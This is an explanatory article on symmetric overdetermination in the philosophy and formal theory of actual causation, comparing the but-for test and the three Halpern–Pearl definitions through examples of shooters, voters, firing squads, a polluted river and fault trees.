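# Symmetric overdetermination and joint causes: voters, firing squads and AI systems that would each have sufficed

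## What is symmetric overdetermination?

Symmetric overdetermination occurs when more people or events contribute to an outcome than it requires, and none of them has a better claim than the others to have caused it. In the usual example, two shooters fire at the same man and their bullets reach his heart at the same instant. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so he would still have died if only one shooter had held fire. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, although together they plainly killed him.

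Voting can produce symmetric overdetermination without precise timing. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2018) describe an eleven-voter election that Mr. B wins 11–0 against Mr. G, although six votes would have been enough. If any one voter had switched to Mr. G, Mr. B would still have won 10–1. If the result had been 6–5, he would have lost if any one of his supporters had switched.

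Puzzles like these belong to the study of actual causation, which asks what caused a particular event, such as a man's death or an election result, rather than whether a general claim like "smoking causes cancer" is true. The standard starting point is the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, traces the idea back to David Hume in 1748 and calls it perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases, where people sue for compensation for a wrong.

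The but-for test works well when Mr. B wins 6–5. Each of his six voters is a but-for cause of his victory, so the test can handle outcomes with several causes. When he wins 11–0, none of the voters passes the test, and neither of the two shooters passes it either. Chockler and Halpern remark that people do sometimes describe the cause of such a victory as "diffuse", and perhaps we can accept that no individual voter caused it. It is much harder to accept that neither shooter caused the death of a man with two bullets in his heart. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, points out that the test errs only by leaving out too many contributors, since it is hard to see how a but-for cause could fail to be a genuine contributor.

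### The two shooters as a causal model

Much of the current work on the problem uses causal models. A causal model is a set of variables together with structural equations, which give the value of each variable in terms of the others. Three variables are enough for the shooters. *A* is 1 if the first shooter fires and 0 if not, *B* does the same for the second shooter, and *D* is 1 if the man dies and 0 if he lives. The equation for *D* is

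*D* = *A* or *B*

so that *D* is 1 whenever at least one of the other two is. The equation runs in one direction only. Halpern compares its equals sign to an assignment in a programming language: settle *A* and *B*, and *D* follows. A death from some other source would not make *A* or *B* equal to 1.

Whether the shooters fire depends on factors outside the model, such as their orders or their grudges. These factors are called exogenous variables, and their values make up the context. In the present context both shooters fire, so *A* = 1 and *B* = 1, and the equation gives *D* = 1. The context and the equations together determine the value of every other variable in the model.

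Intervening on a variable shows what would have happened if its value had been different. To intervene on *A*, one replaces its equation with *A* = 0, leaves every other equation alone and solves again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill, whose flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. If someone sets the flame to low by other means, the meat comes out rare, but the gas knob stays where it was. An intervention can change only that variable and those that depend on it, so setting *A* to 0 removes one shot and the second shooter still fires.

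*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) defines the but-for test exactly. In a given model and context, the event *X* = *x* is a but-for cause of an outcome if both actually happen and setting *X* to some other value *x′*, while intervening on nothing else, would prevent the outcome. The middle column below applies this test to the two shooters.

| Intervention | If *D* = *A* or *B* | If *D* = *A* and *B* |
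|---|---|---|
| None (both fire) | he dies | he dies |
| Set *A* to 0 | he dies | he lives |
| Set *B* to 0 | he dies | he lives |
| Set both to 0 | he lives | he lives |

The right-hand column describes a different shooting, in which the man would survive either wound alone but dies from the two together, so each shooter is a but-for cause. Halpern draws the same contrast with a forest fire in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. In one version either is enough to burn the forest down, and in the other it takes both. The actual events are the same in both versions of each example, and all anyone could have observed is two shots and a death, or a lightning bolt, a match and a fire. The versions differ only in the equation, which specifies what would have happened under other circumstances.

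In the two elections, by contrast, the rule is the same and only the context differs. Halpern models the vote with twelve variables, one for each voter and one for the winner, and the equation for the winner is majority rule at both 11–0 and 6–5. Defeating Mr. B takes one switched vote at 6–5 and six at 11–0. So we need to know both the rule and what each contributor did to tell whether contributors are redundant.

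Halpern argues that it isn't circular to define causes with a model that already contains causal relationships, because the equations express the effects of interventions, and people usually agree about those. Two lawyers can accept every row of the table and still disagree about whether the first shooter caused the death. They need a further rule for getting from the model to a verdict, which the but-for test was supposed to provide.

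One objection is that neither shot was redundant. Two bullets do more damage than one, and perhaps the man died a fraction of a second sooner. If "the death" means exactly this death in all its detail, it would not have occurred without both shots. Lewis (1986), in his *Postscripts to "Causation"*, answered this objection with the example of a gentle soldier. Eight members of a firing squad shoot and a ninth does not. If the difference between seven bullets and eight makes it a different death, so does the difference between eight and nine, and the soldier who refused to shoot becomes as much a cause of the death as the men who fired. In another of Lewis's examples, Boddie eats a large dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The full stomach slows the poison and so changes the time of his death, but nobody thinks the dinner killed him. One could apply the strict standard only to the bullets.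 Lewis did not rule that out, but he thought the work of explaining such a double standard had not even begun.

This seems right, and a causal model at least makes the issue explicit, because the modeller has to choose the outcome variable. *D* has two values, and *D* = 1 whether the death is from one bullet or two. Every voter is a but-for cause of Mr. B's winning by exactly 11–0, but why he won by that margin is a different question from why he won.

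Symmetric overdetermination is not rare. Any election won by a comfortable margin is a familiar case. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, gives the example of one big rock that breaks a window. Its eastern and western halves would each have broken the window, and they arrive at the same time because they are parts of the same rock. Schaffer is replying to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who held that two rocks could strike a window together only through a conspiracy or a remarkable coincidence.

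### Overdetermination and preemption

The but-for test also fails in preemption, where one process brings about the outcome and cuts off a backup that would otherwise have done so. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Her throw is not a but-for cause, since Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her, but she is still the one who broke it. In symmetric overdetermination, the two events have equal claims to be causes. As Lewis put it, "Both or neither must count as causes." If the rocks had hit together, Suzy and Billy would be in the same position as the two shooters. The shooters would be a case of preemption if one had lowered his gun on seeing the other pull the trigger, which is roughly the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001).

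A model that records only the two throws and the shattering cannot represent the difference, because its equation has the same form as *D* = *A* or *B*. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a variable for each rock, recording whether it hits. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it. Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's has not hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. The asymmetry appears in the actual context, where the variable for Billy's hit is 0. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses the two patterns as the archetypes for its synthetic tests.

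"Equal claims" is a matter of judgment, though, and people who hold different theories of causation may judge it differently. Dyrkolbotn deals with this by defining both notions while leaving the theory open. A theory of causation, for his purposes, is any rule that takes a causal model and an outcome and returns the variables that count as causes. Relative to whichever theory one has chosen:

- An *overdetermining cause* is a cause under the theory that is not a but-for cause.
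- A *putative cause* is a variable that would become a but-for cause, with its own value unchanged, if one altered some of the causes that the theory recognises and perhaps held some other variables at their actual values.
- A *preempted cause* is a putative cause that is not a cause under the theory.

If the theory counts both shots as causes, both are overdetermining causes, because neither is a but-for cause. The same goes for the eleven voters. If the theory instead counts Suzy's throw as a cause but not Billy's, then Billy's throw is preempted. It is a putative cause, because the shattering depends on it when Suzy's throw is set to 0, but the theory excludes it as an actual cause. Suzy's throw, oddly, counts as an overdetermining cause, because it is a cause but not a but-for cause. Dyrkolbotn's term is therefore wider than symmetric overdetermination, which also requires that no contributor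 preempts another.

The restriction on what one may alter matters most for votes. In Dyrkolbotn's example, a Trump voter in Pennsylvania, which Trump won, is a putative cause of his presidency, because one can switch other Trump votes until this one becomes decisive. A Trump voter in New York, which Trump lost, is not a putative cause, because making that vote decisive would require switching his opponents' votes to him, and those votes are not among the causes of his winning.

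Under these definitions, there could be no overdetermining causes if the but-for test were a complete account of causation. Anyone who calls the two shooters overdetermining causes has therefore already rejected that view of the test.

Dyrkolbotn does take a position, adding the principle that preemption requires proof. A candidate cause should count as a cause unless some variable, itself not a cause, shows that something blocked it. The variable for whether Billy's rock hits shows this for his throw. There is no such variable for either of the two shooters, so a theory that counted one shot as a cause and dismissed the other would break the principle, and Lewis's "both or neither" follows.

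The principle is more contentious when the contributions are unequal. In one example, Julie gives Bob a full lethal dose of poison and Jane gives him half of one. Only Julie's dose is a but-for cause of his death, but nothing stopped Jane's poison from working, and Dyrkolbotn argues that she contributed. Jane's dose does not count as a cause under the NESS test from legal theory, which requires a cause to be a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. The three successive Halpern–Pearl definitions of actual causation give different results for her. Theorists have therefore not settled which cases count as overdetermination, although the case of the two shooters clearly does.

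### Why the label matters

Schaffer points out that people use causes to predict and explain events, to work out how to change them, and to decide who is morally responsible. He imagines two vandals whose rocks hit a window at the same moment, one of whom tells the court that he didn't do it. The judge would probably reject this plea. But a court that applied only the but-for test would have to accept it from both vandals, because either rock alone would have broken the window. The owner of the window would then recover nothing.

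Formal measures of responsibility also depend on what counts as a cause. Chockler and Halpern assign each contributor a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1, and anything that is not a cause gets 0. If only but-for causes counted as causes, none of the eleven voters who elected Mr. B 11–0 would have any responsibility for his victory, while each of the six who elected him 6–5 would have full responsibility.

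The problem takes a more practical form in accident prevention. An investigator who wants to stop an accident from happening again may consider the contributing faults one at a time and ask whether the accident would have happened without each. If two faults were each sufficient to cause it, the answer is yes both times. The investigator may then conclude that neither fault needs repair, even though repairing both would have prevented the accident.

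## Is each shooter or voter a cause, or only part of one?

The but-for test changes a single event and lets everything else follow from that change, so neither shot counts as a cause when two shooters each fire a fatal shot. There are two natural ways to loosen the test. In their original definition of 2001 and their updated definition of 2005, Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl first alter the surroundings, say by supposing that the second shooter held his fire, and then ask whether the first shot makes a difference. In his modified definition of 2015, Halpern instead changes several events at once and asks whether the outcome disappears when they all change. Each shot is therefore a cause of the death under the older definitions, while under the modified one the two shots together are a cause and each shot is part of it.

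### The three clauses

Write **X** = **x** for the candidate cause, where **X** is a list of one or more variables and **x** gives their actual values. Write φ for the outcome and ¬φ for its absence, and let [**Y** ← **y**] φ mean that φ would hold if one intervened to set the variables **Y** to the values **y**. In a model *M* and a context *u*, **X** = **x** is a cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

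- AC1: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ (**X** = **x**) ∧ φ. In words, the candidate cause and the outcome both actually happen.
- AC2: the outcome depends on **X** = **x**, in a sense that differs from one version to the next.
- AC3: **X** is minimal, so no smaller part of the list satisfies AC1 and AC2.

If several events together satisfy the definition, they form a conjunctive cause, and each event is part of a cause. AC3 excludes events that the conjunction doesn't need. Halpern points out that without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so would dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

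AC2 does most of the work. The original version sorts the model's variables, leaving aside those that make up the context, into two groups. **Z** contains **X** and whatever carries its influence to the outcome, and **W** contains the rest. There must be some such division, some alternative values **x′** for **X** and some values **w** for **W** for which both of these hold:

- (a) [**X** ← **x′**, **W** ← **w**] ¬φ
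- (b) [**X** ← **x**, **W** ← **w**, **Z′** ← **z**₀] φ for every subset **Z′** of **Z**, where **z**₀ gives the actual values

Part (a) is the but-for test under altered conditions, since the values **w** may differ from the variables' actual values. Part (b) requires the outcome to return when the candidate cause is restored and the alterations stay in place, no matter which variables in **Z** are also returned to their actual values.

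Part (b) keeps Billy's throw from counting as a cause, which is the result we want because Suzy's rock reached the bottle first. His throw passes part (a), because without Suzy's throw the bottle would have shattered if he threw and survived if he didn't. But it fails part (b), which lets us restore the fact that his rock never hit the bottle. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock doesn't hit, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws. Suzy's throw passes part (b) because her rock did hit.

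The updated version keeps part (a) and makes part (b) stricter:

- (bᵘ) [**X** ← **x**, **W′** ← **w**, **Z′** ← **z**₀] φ for every subset **W′** of **W** and every subset **Z′** of **Z**

So the outcome must also come back if one makes only some of the alterations to the surroundings, or none of them.

The modified version replaces all of this with a single condition. There must be some set **W** of variables, with actual values **w**₀, and some alternative values **x′** for which

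- (aᵐ) [**X** ← **x′**, **W** ← **w**₀] ¬φ

We may hold other variables at their actual values while changing the candidate cause, but we may not give them new values. Part (b) is unnecessary because returning **X** to its actual values, with **W** also at its actual values, restores the actual situation, in which AC1 already guarantees the outcome. Suzy's throw passes because the bottle survives if we hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value of 0 and she doesn't throw. Billy's throw fails because there is no such variable to hold fixed.

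The set **W**, the values assigned to it and the alternative values **x′** together make up a witness, which shows that the outcome depends on the candidate. The outcome depends on a but-for cause without intervening on any other variable, so **W** can be empty and the event is a cause under all three versions. The versions can differ only on events that fail the but-for test. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* adopts the modified version, although earlier probabilistic extensions of actual causation started from the original.

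### The forest fire and the two shooters

In Halpern's forest fire example, *L* is 1 if lightning strikes, *M* is 1 if the arsonist drops a match, and *F* is 1 if the forest burns down. Both *L* and *M* are actually 1. In the first scenario, either is enough to burn down the forest, so *F* = *L* or *M*.

To test whether the lightning is a cause under the original definition, we put *M* in **W** and set it to 0. The forest then survives without lightning, which satisfies part (a), and burns with it, which satisfies part (b), so the lightning is a cause. The updated definition adds only one check, that the forest also burns when the lightning strikes and *M* keeps its actual value, and this is what happened. The same argument with the match and the lightning swapped shows that the match is also a cause.

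Under the modified definition, we can hold *M* at 1 or leave it alone, but we can't set it to 0. Either way, the forest burns whatever the lightning does, so the lightning is not a cause by itself. Neither is the match, for the same reason. If we change *L* and *M* together, the forest survives, and since neither change is enough by itself, the pair also satisfies AC3. So *L* = 1 ∧ *M* = 1 is a conjunctive cause, and the lightning and the match are its parts.

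Now suppose the fire needed both the lightning and the match, so that *F* = *L* and *M*. Each is then a but-for cause, so all three definitions count each as a cause by itself. Under the modified definition, the pair is no longer a cause, because AC3 excludes any list with a member that is a cause by itself.

A conjunctive cause lists what would have had to be different for the outcome not to happen, rather than what it took to produce the outcome. If either the lightning or the match was enough to burn down the forest, both would have had to be absent to save it, so together they form a single cause with two parts. If the fire needed both, removing either one would have prevented it, so each is a separate cause. This can look backwards, because the events that had to work together are the ones counted separately.

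Halpern and Pearl discuss the same two arsonist scenarios in *Causes and Explanations* (2000; final version 2005). When either match is enough to burn down the forest, a purely counterfactual definition would make the cause a disjunction, because the forest would still be standing if neither arsonist had dropped a match. They decided against disjunctive causes, though they admitted to having no strong intuition about them, and their definition makes each arsonist a cause in both scenarios. They also considered allowing variables to be frozen only at their actual values, a restriction Halpern later adopted. They rejected it because they thought some genuine causes, such as the arsonists, show up only under a wider range of tests.

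Halpern grants that the older definitions arguably have an advantage because they classify the lightning and the match as causes outright. He says his own definition has the advantage that it can distinguish the two scenarios, which the older ones can't.

The equation for the two shooters is *D* = *A* or *B*, which has the same form as the equation for the first forest fire. The table applies each version to the first shot.

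| Version | What one may do with the second shot | If the first shooter holds fire | Verdict on the first shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | set *B* to 0 | the man lives | a cause |
| Updated | set *B* to 0, then check that he still dies if *A* = 1 and *B* goes back to 1 | the man lives | a cause |
| Modified | only hold *B* at 1 | the man dies | part of a cause, with the second shot |

When it takes both wounds to kill him, each shot is a cause under all three versions.

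### A captain gives the order

In Pearl's well-known version of the firing squad, a captain gives the order, and both riflemen obey and shoot accurately. Let *C* be 1 if the captain gives the order. The equations are *A* = *C*, *B* = *C* and *D* = *A* or *B*, and the context sets *C* to 1.

If *C* is 0, neither man fires and the prisoner lives, so the order is a but-for cause and a cause under every version of the definition. Adding the captain doesn't change the status of the shots. Setting *A* to 0 leaves the order in force, so the second rifleman still fires. Under the original and updated definitions, each shot is a cause because the death would depend on it if the other man disobeyed. Under the modified definition, the two shots are a cause only together. The order and a shot can't form a conjunctive cause, because changing the order is enough by itself and AC3 excludes unnecessary conjuncts.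 Under the modified definition, the order and the pair of shots are therefore separate causes of the death.

The modified definition lets us hold variables fixed but never requires it, and this matters for the captain's order. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed a similar definition in 2001 that examines one causal path at a time and requires us to freeze everything off the path. Halpern tests it on a model with the captain's equations. Along the path through the first rifleman, we must freeze the second man's shot at 1, so the prisoner dies whatever the captain does. The path through the second rifleman gives the same result. The order that made both men fire would therefore not be a cause, which is hard to accept.

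Suppose that the captain now fires too, alongside one rifleman, and that the model uses the single variable *C* for his ordering and firing. Then *B* = *C* and *D* = *C* or *B*. Setting *C* to 0 saves the prisoner. Setting *B* to 0 doesn't, because the captain still shoots, and any list that contains both variables fails AC3. So the rifleman is not even part of a cause, although his bullet was fatal. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) mentions a similar verdict, in which Halpern's theory counts only the gang leader as a cause of the victim's death. One remedy is to give the captain's shot a variable separate from his order. The two shots then form a conjunctive cause again, and the rifleman's shot is part of it.

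### Counting the votes

In the eleven-voter election between Mr. B and Mr. G, the older definitions count everyone who voted for the winner as a cause, whatever the margin. Suppose Mr. B wins 9–2. To test one of his nine voters, we switch three of the others to Mr. G, which makes the result 6–5 and the tested voter's vote decisive. If fewer than three switch, Mr. B wins by a wider margin, so the stricter part (bᵘ) also holds. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) likewise counts everyone who voted for the winner as a cause under both definitions.

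Halpern and Pearl add a vote-counting machine to show why part (b) requires only that the outcome return. Two people vote for a measure that needs one vote, and the machine records 2. To test the first vote, we remove the second, and the total falls to 1. The measure still passes, which is all part (b) requires. If part (b) had required every variable between the vote and the result to keep its actual value, neither voter would be a cause.

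Under the modified definition we have to find the smallest groups of votes whose switching would defeat Mr. B. Holding other votes at their actual values doesn't help, since they would stay where they are anyway. Let *v* be the number of votes he received and *q* the number he needed. He loses once he is down to *q* − 1 votes, so the number that must switch is

*v* − (*q* − 1) = *v* − *q* + 1

Any group of that size is a conjunctive cause. Changing the votes of a smaller group would leave him with a majority, and a larger group fails AC3 because it includes votes that didn't need to change. At 9–2 the size is 9 − 6 + 1 = 4, and there are 126 ways to choose four of his nine voters. The table's last column counts the minimal sufficient sets, which are the groups of exactly six of the votes he received.

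| Result | Votes in each cause | Number of causes | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 7–4 | 2 | 21 | 7 |
| 8–3 | 3 | 56 | 28 |
| 9–2 | 4 | 126 | 84 |
| 10–1 | 5 | 252 | 210 |
| 11–0 | 6 | 462 | 462 |

If Mr. B beats Mr. G 6–5, each vote for Mr. B is by itself a cause of his win. If he wins 11–0, there are 462 causes, each made up of six votes, and every voter is part of many of them. Votes for Mr. G are never part of a cause, because switching them would only have helped Mr. B.

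### Joint causes and minimal sufficient sets

A conjunctive cause need not be enough to bring about the result. At 9–2, it consists of four votes that Mr. B could not have lost together and still won, although election requires six. A minimal sufficient set consists of six votes, which would have elected him without the other three. Any four of the nine votes are a cause because they overlap with every group of six. If they missed some group of six entirely, that group would still elect him.

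The difference doesn't show up in the most common example in the literature, an 11–0 vote. There, the number of votes needed to win happens to equal the number that would have to switch to change the result, so the two families contain the same sets. They differ at every narrower margin in the table.

The minimal sufficient sets and the conjunctive causes are different sets, but the same voters appear in both families. Suppose a voter at 9–2 belongs to a minimal sufficient set of six. If she and the three supporters outside the set switch their votes, Mr. B is left with five votes and loses. He would win if any one of the four switched back, so the four form a conjunctive cause. Conversely, if she belongs to a conjunctive cause of four and only the other three switch, the six remaining votes include hers and form a minimal sufficient set. This pairs each minimal sufficient set that contains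 her with exactly one conjunctive cause that contains her. Each of the nine voters belongs to 56 sets of each kind.

When contributions are unequal, the group at the end of either step may contain members it doesn't need. We then have to remove them, but the contributor we started with always stays, because her removal makes the difference. A contributor is therefore part of a cause under the modified definition exactly when she belongs to a minimal sufficient set. The NESS test from legal theory identifies the same people.

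The argument assumes that the contributions and the outcome are all-or-nothing, that adding a contribution never prevents the outcome, and that no contributor influences another. The case of the captain who both orders his rifleman to fire and fires himself violates the last assumption, because the order influences the rifleman. The rifleman's shot was sufficient for the death by itself, so it forms a minimal sufficient set with one member, but it is not part of any cause.

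Engineers can apply these definitions to fault trees, which are diagrams that show how component failures combine, through "and" and "or" gates, into the failure of a whole system. A tree's minimal cut sets are the smallest groups of component failures that bring the system down, and its minimal path sets are the smallest groups of components that keep it running as long as they all work. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, prove that once a system has failed, the modified definition picks out minimal path sets in the part of the tree that failed. These are the smallest sets of repairs that would have prevented the accident. They also prove that when all the failures in a minimal cut set have occurred, each is a cause by itself under the original and updated definitions. Checking whether a particular group of failures is a cause under the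 modified definition is quick, but listing all such groups can take exponentially long in the number of components because there can be so many of them. Eleven voters already produce 462.

### How the verdicts are related

For shooters and voters, the three definitions pick out the same individuals but differ in whether each one counts as a cause or as part of one. One direction of this agreement holds in every model, by Halpern's Theorem 2.3. If an event is part of a cause under the modified definition, it is a cause by itself under both the original and the updated definitions.

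The 9–2 vote illustrates the idea of the proof. When four votes form a conjunctive cause, switching any three of them makes the fourth decisive, as the older definitions require.

In general, suppose that *X*₁ = *x*₁ is one of several events in a conjunctive cause. We change all the others, treat those changes as alterations to the surroundings, and keep holding whatever the modified definition held. If we now change *X*₁ as well, we have made the whole conjunctive change, so the outcome disappears and part (a) is satisfied. If we then return *X*₁ to its actual value, the outcome must come back. Otherwise, changing the other events would have been enough without *X*₁, which AC3 rules out. The remaining checks in (b) and (bᵘ) work the same way. If the outcome vanished when we restored some further variable to its actual value, or when we undid some of the alterations, then a shorter list of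 changes, with those variables held at their actual values, would have been enough. AC3 rules that out too.

The captain's rifleman shows that the converse is false, since the older definitions count his shot as a cause. But cases like his are not very common in the literature. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* finds that, if "part of a cause" is read as "cause", the modified and updated definitions disagree on only three examples in Halpern's 2015 paper. In each, some variable can take more than two values.

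*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) describes a case on which all three versions give different answers. A candidate wins if the first voter supports her, or if two scanners both record the second voter's support. The first voter has access to the scanners and will set them to read 0 if she votes against the candidate. In fact, both voters support the candidate and both scanners read 1. Are the scanner readings causes of the candidate's win?

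- Under the original definition each reading is a cause by itself. Suppose that the first voter had voted against the candidate and that the other scanner had still read 1. The win then depends on this scanner.
- The updated definition rejects that argument, because we must also consider making only the first of the two alterations. The other scanner then reads 0 and the candidate loses. The two readings together do pass, so they form a conjunctive cause.
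- The modified definition counts neither reading, even as a part. The first voter did vote for the candidate, and her vote is enough whatever the scanners read.

Halpern used this case to correct an earlier claim that causes under the updated definition are always single events. He also proved that the updated definition yields no conjunctive causes when other variables in the model can't affect the contributors. This result covers independent shooters and voters. Under the original definition, a cause is always a single event.

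The case that led to the updated definition involves a loaded gun. Mark Hopkins and Pearl imagined a prisoner who dies if one man loads a gun and a second man fires it, or if a third man loads and fires his own. Let *L* stand for the loading, *S* for the second man's shot and *T* for the third man's, so that

*D* = (*L* and *S*) or *T*

In fact the first man loads the gun, the second never fires, and the third shoots the prisoner dead. The third man's shot is a but-for cause. The original definition also counts loading the gun as a cause, although nobody fired that gun and loading it had nothing to do with the death. If *S* is set to 1 and *T* to 0, the second man fires and the third doesn't. The prisoner then dies if the gun is loaded and lives if it isn't, and both (a) and (b) hold.

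The updated definition blocks this by requiring that the prisoner still die when we make only the second alteration. He lives if *T* is 0 and *S* keeps its actual value of 0, whether or not the gun is loaded. The modified definition does not involve supposing that the second man fired. Saving the prisoner requires stopping the third man and nothing more, so the loading is not even part of a cause.

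The original definition also gives the right answer if we add a variable for whether the loaded gun goes off. The variable's actual value is 0, and because part (b) lets us restore that value, the loading no longer counts as a cause. Caltais and colleagues find the same pattern in a canal lock in Utrecht, where people watching an underwater camera online can ring a "fish doorbell" to have the lock opened. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both miss the fish. Suppose the power is out and the public has missed the fish, but the operator is watching. The original definition counts the public's lapse as a cause of the lock staying shut, but no longer does so if the model includes a variable for whether anyone raised the alert.

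## When do the details of the case or the model change the verdict?

The two shooters contribute equally, as do the eleven voters. In these cases, the three Halpern–Pearl definitions differ only over whether each contributor is a cause or part of one. When contributions are unequal, the definitions can also disagree about whether a contributor is even part of a cause. The answer can depend on what the other contributors might have done instead and on which variables the modeller includes.

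### The polluted river

Halpern imagines that company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. The table shows how the verdict varies with the amount needed to kill the fish.

| Lethal amount | Without A | Without B | Original and updated definitions | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | fish live | fish live | each is a cause | each is a cause |
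| 80 kg | fish live | fish die | A is a cause; B's status depends on A's options | only A is a cause |
| 50 kg | fish die | fish die | each is a cause | A and B together are a cause |

If it takes 120 kg to kill the fish, both companies' dumping is needed. If it takes 50 kg, either company's is enough, as with the two shooters. The new case is 80 kg, where only A dumped enough by itself.

If A had dumped nothing, the river would have held only B's 60 kg and the fish would have lived, so A is a but-for cause. But B's discharge makes no difference as long as A dumps 100 kg, and the modified definition doesn't let us lower A's discharge while testing B alone. AC3 also excludes the two discharges as a joint cause, because changing A's is enough to save the fish. So B is not even part of a cause, although its pollutant was also in the river.

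The original and updated definitions do let us lower A's discharge. B's 60 kg makes a difference only if A dumps at least 20 kg but less than 80 kg. Below that range the total isn't lethal, and above it the fish die even without B. So B is a cause if A could have dumped 50 kg, but not if A could only have dumped 100 kg or nothing, perhaps because it empties a single tank. Halpern doubts that B's status should depend on which amounts A could have dumped, but he doesn't say what the right answer is.

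Dyrkolbotn's example of two poisoners shows that the modified definition has a similar problem. Julie gives Bob a full lethal dose and Jane gives him half of one, so the case has the same structure as the river at 80 kg. If Julie could have given nothing, Jane's dose is not part of a cause. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, the two doses together are a cause and Jane's is part of it, because Bob would have lived if both women had given less but not if only one had. Likewise, B becomes part of a cause if A could have cut its discharge to 50 kg but no further.

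Splitting the larger contributor in two also makes the smaller one part of a cause again. Dyrkolbotn replaces Julie with Mary and Mia, who each give Bob 99% of a lethal dose. Saving him would now take a change by two of the three women, so Jane is part of a cause, although her share of the poison is smaller than before. In the river case, the amounts from A and B can stay the same, at 160 kg in total. Suppose A's 100 kg came from two plants that dumped 50 kg each, and the modeller gives each plant its own variable. The fish would still die if only one of the three discharges stopped but would live if any two did, so B is part of a cause.

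The legal theorist Richard Wright, who developed the NESS test, divides the pollution into units. According to adambrown.info's *wright causation in tort law*, a set of notes on his work, he ignores two surplus units and treats each unit as necessary to a set that contains only four of the others. We can divide A's 100 kg in the same way. If we combine 50 kg of it with B's 60 kg, the total of 110 kg is enough to kill the fish, but the 50 kg alone is not, so B is a necessary element of a sufficient set. The plain NESS test leaves B out because it treats A's discharge as a single item, and any set that contains all 100 kg is sufficient without B.

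Wright's method has the advantage of not depending on what A could have done, since A really did dump those 50 kg. Its drawback is that any contribution counts, however small. If B had dumped a single kilogram, we could have combined it with 79 kg of A's.

Dyrkolbotn would accept that consequence. He argues that any minimum size for a cause would be arbitrary, and that anything that contributes should count as a cause. Under the modified definition, the size of a contribution doesn't determine whether it is a cause. Jane is not part of a cause if she gives 99% of a lethal dose and Julie gives a full one, but she is a cause by herself if she gives 1% and Julie gives 99%.

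He blames AC3 and says he has seen no argument for minimality as a principle of causal reasoning. AC3 is meant to exclude irrelevant events like the sneeze that accompanied the lit cigarette, but B's pollutant does kill fish. The modified definition does correctly identify what would have had to be different, since stopping A would have saved the fish and stopping B would not. But it is less satisfactory if we want to know what poisoned the river.

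The law typically counts B as a contributing cause. Halpern suggests judging B by its degree of blame, which depends on what B should have expected. If B didn't know how much A would dump, it can deserve some blame without being a cause. But if B knew that A would dump 100 kg, B's expected degree of responsibility would be 0, and it could pollute the river without any blame.

### A third candidate with no votes

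In the river case, B's status depends on the range of values the modeller allows for A's discharge. The range of a variable can also matter in elections. In *Actual causation and simple voting scenarios*, Livengood (2013) gives an example in which a candidate who receives no votes changes who counts as a cause. The American Prospect (2011) quotes him as telling a blogger that theories of causation were "saying weird things about three-candidate elections".

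Suppose Mr. B beats Mr. G 17–2. The two votes for Mr. G are not causes of Mr. B's victory under any of the definitions, because switching them to Mr. B would only have increased his lead. Now suppose Ms. H is also on the ballot but gets no votes, so the result is 17–2–0. To test whether one of Mr. G's voters is a cause under the updated definition, we first move eight of Mr. B's voters to Ms. H.

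| Situation | Mr. B | Mr. G | Ms. H | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual vote | 17 | 2 | 0 | Mr. B wins |
| Eight of Mr. B's voters switch to Ms. H | 9 | 2 | 8 | Mr. B wins |
| The tested voter also switches to Ms. H | 9 | 1 | 9 | tie |

Mr. B now wins only if the tested voter stays with Mr. G. If fewer than eight of Mr. B's voters switch, he wins by more, so the stricter part (bᵘ) also holds. Each vote for Mr. G is therefore a cause of Mr. B's victory. With only two candidates, Mr. G's voters could switch only to Mr. B. Ms. H gives them another way to hurt Mr. B, and the updated definition counts their votes as causes because they didn't use it.

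Under the modified definition, we look for the smallest groups of votes that would have prevented Mr. B's victory by switching. If eight of his voters switch to Mr. G, he loses 10–9. If only seven switch, he keeps 10 of the 19 votes and still wins. So any group that could have stopped him contains at least eight of his voters. Since those eight are enough, AC3 excludes any group that also includes one of Mr. G's voters. The causes are therefore the sets of eight votes for Mr. B, and there are 24,310 of them whether or not Ms. H is on the ballot.

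In this case minimality gives the result most people want, but it excludes the losing voters only because Mr. B has a majority. Suppose instead that he wins 9–5–5. If four of Mr. G's voters had switched to Ms. H, she would have tied with Mr. B, and three would not have been enough. These four votes for a losing candidate are therefore a conjunctive cause of Mr. B's victory. This is less strange than the 17–2–0 result, because here Mr. B won against a divided opposition.

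Livengood also asks about people who don't vote. Jack and Jill live in an overwhelmingly Republican district, and both stay at home. Jill normally votes Democrat but is disgusted with the process. Jack normally votes Republican but assumes, correctly, that his vote won't matter. In a simple model, the updated definition makes both abstentions causes of the Republican victory, because either of them could have voted Democrat. The modified definition doesn't always avoid this result. If the Republican won 17–2, the election would have been a 10–10 tie if seven Republican voters had switched and Jack had voted Democrat. No smaller subset of those changes would have prevented the victory, so Jack's abstention is part of a cause.

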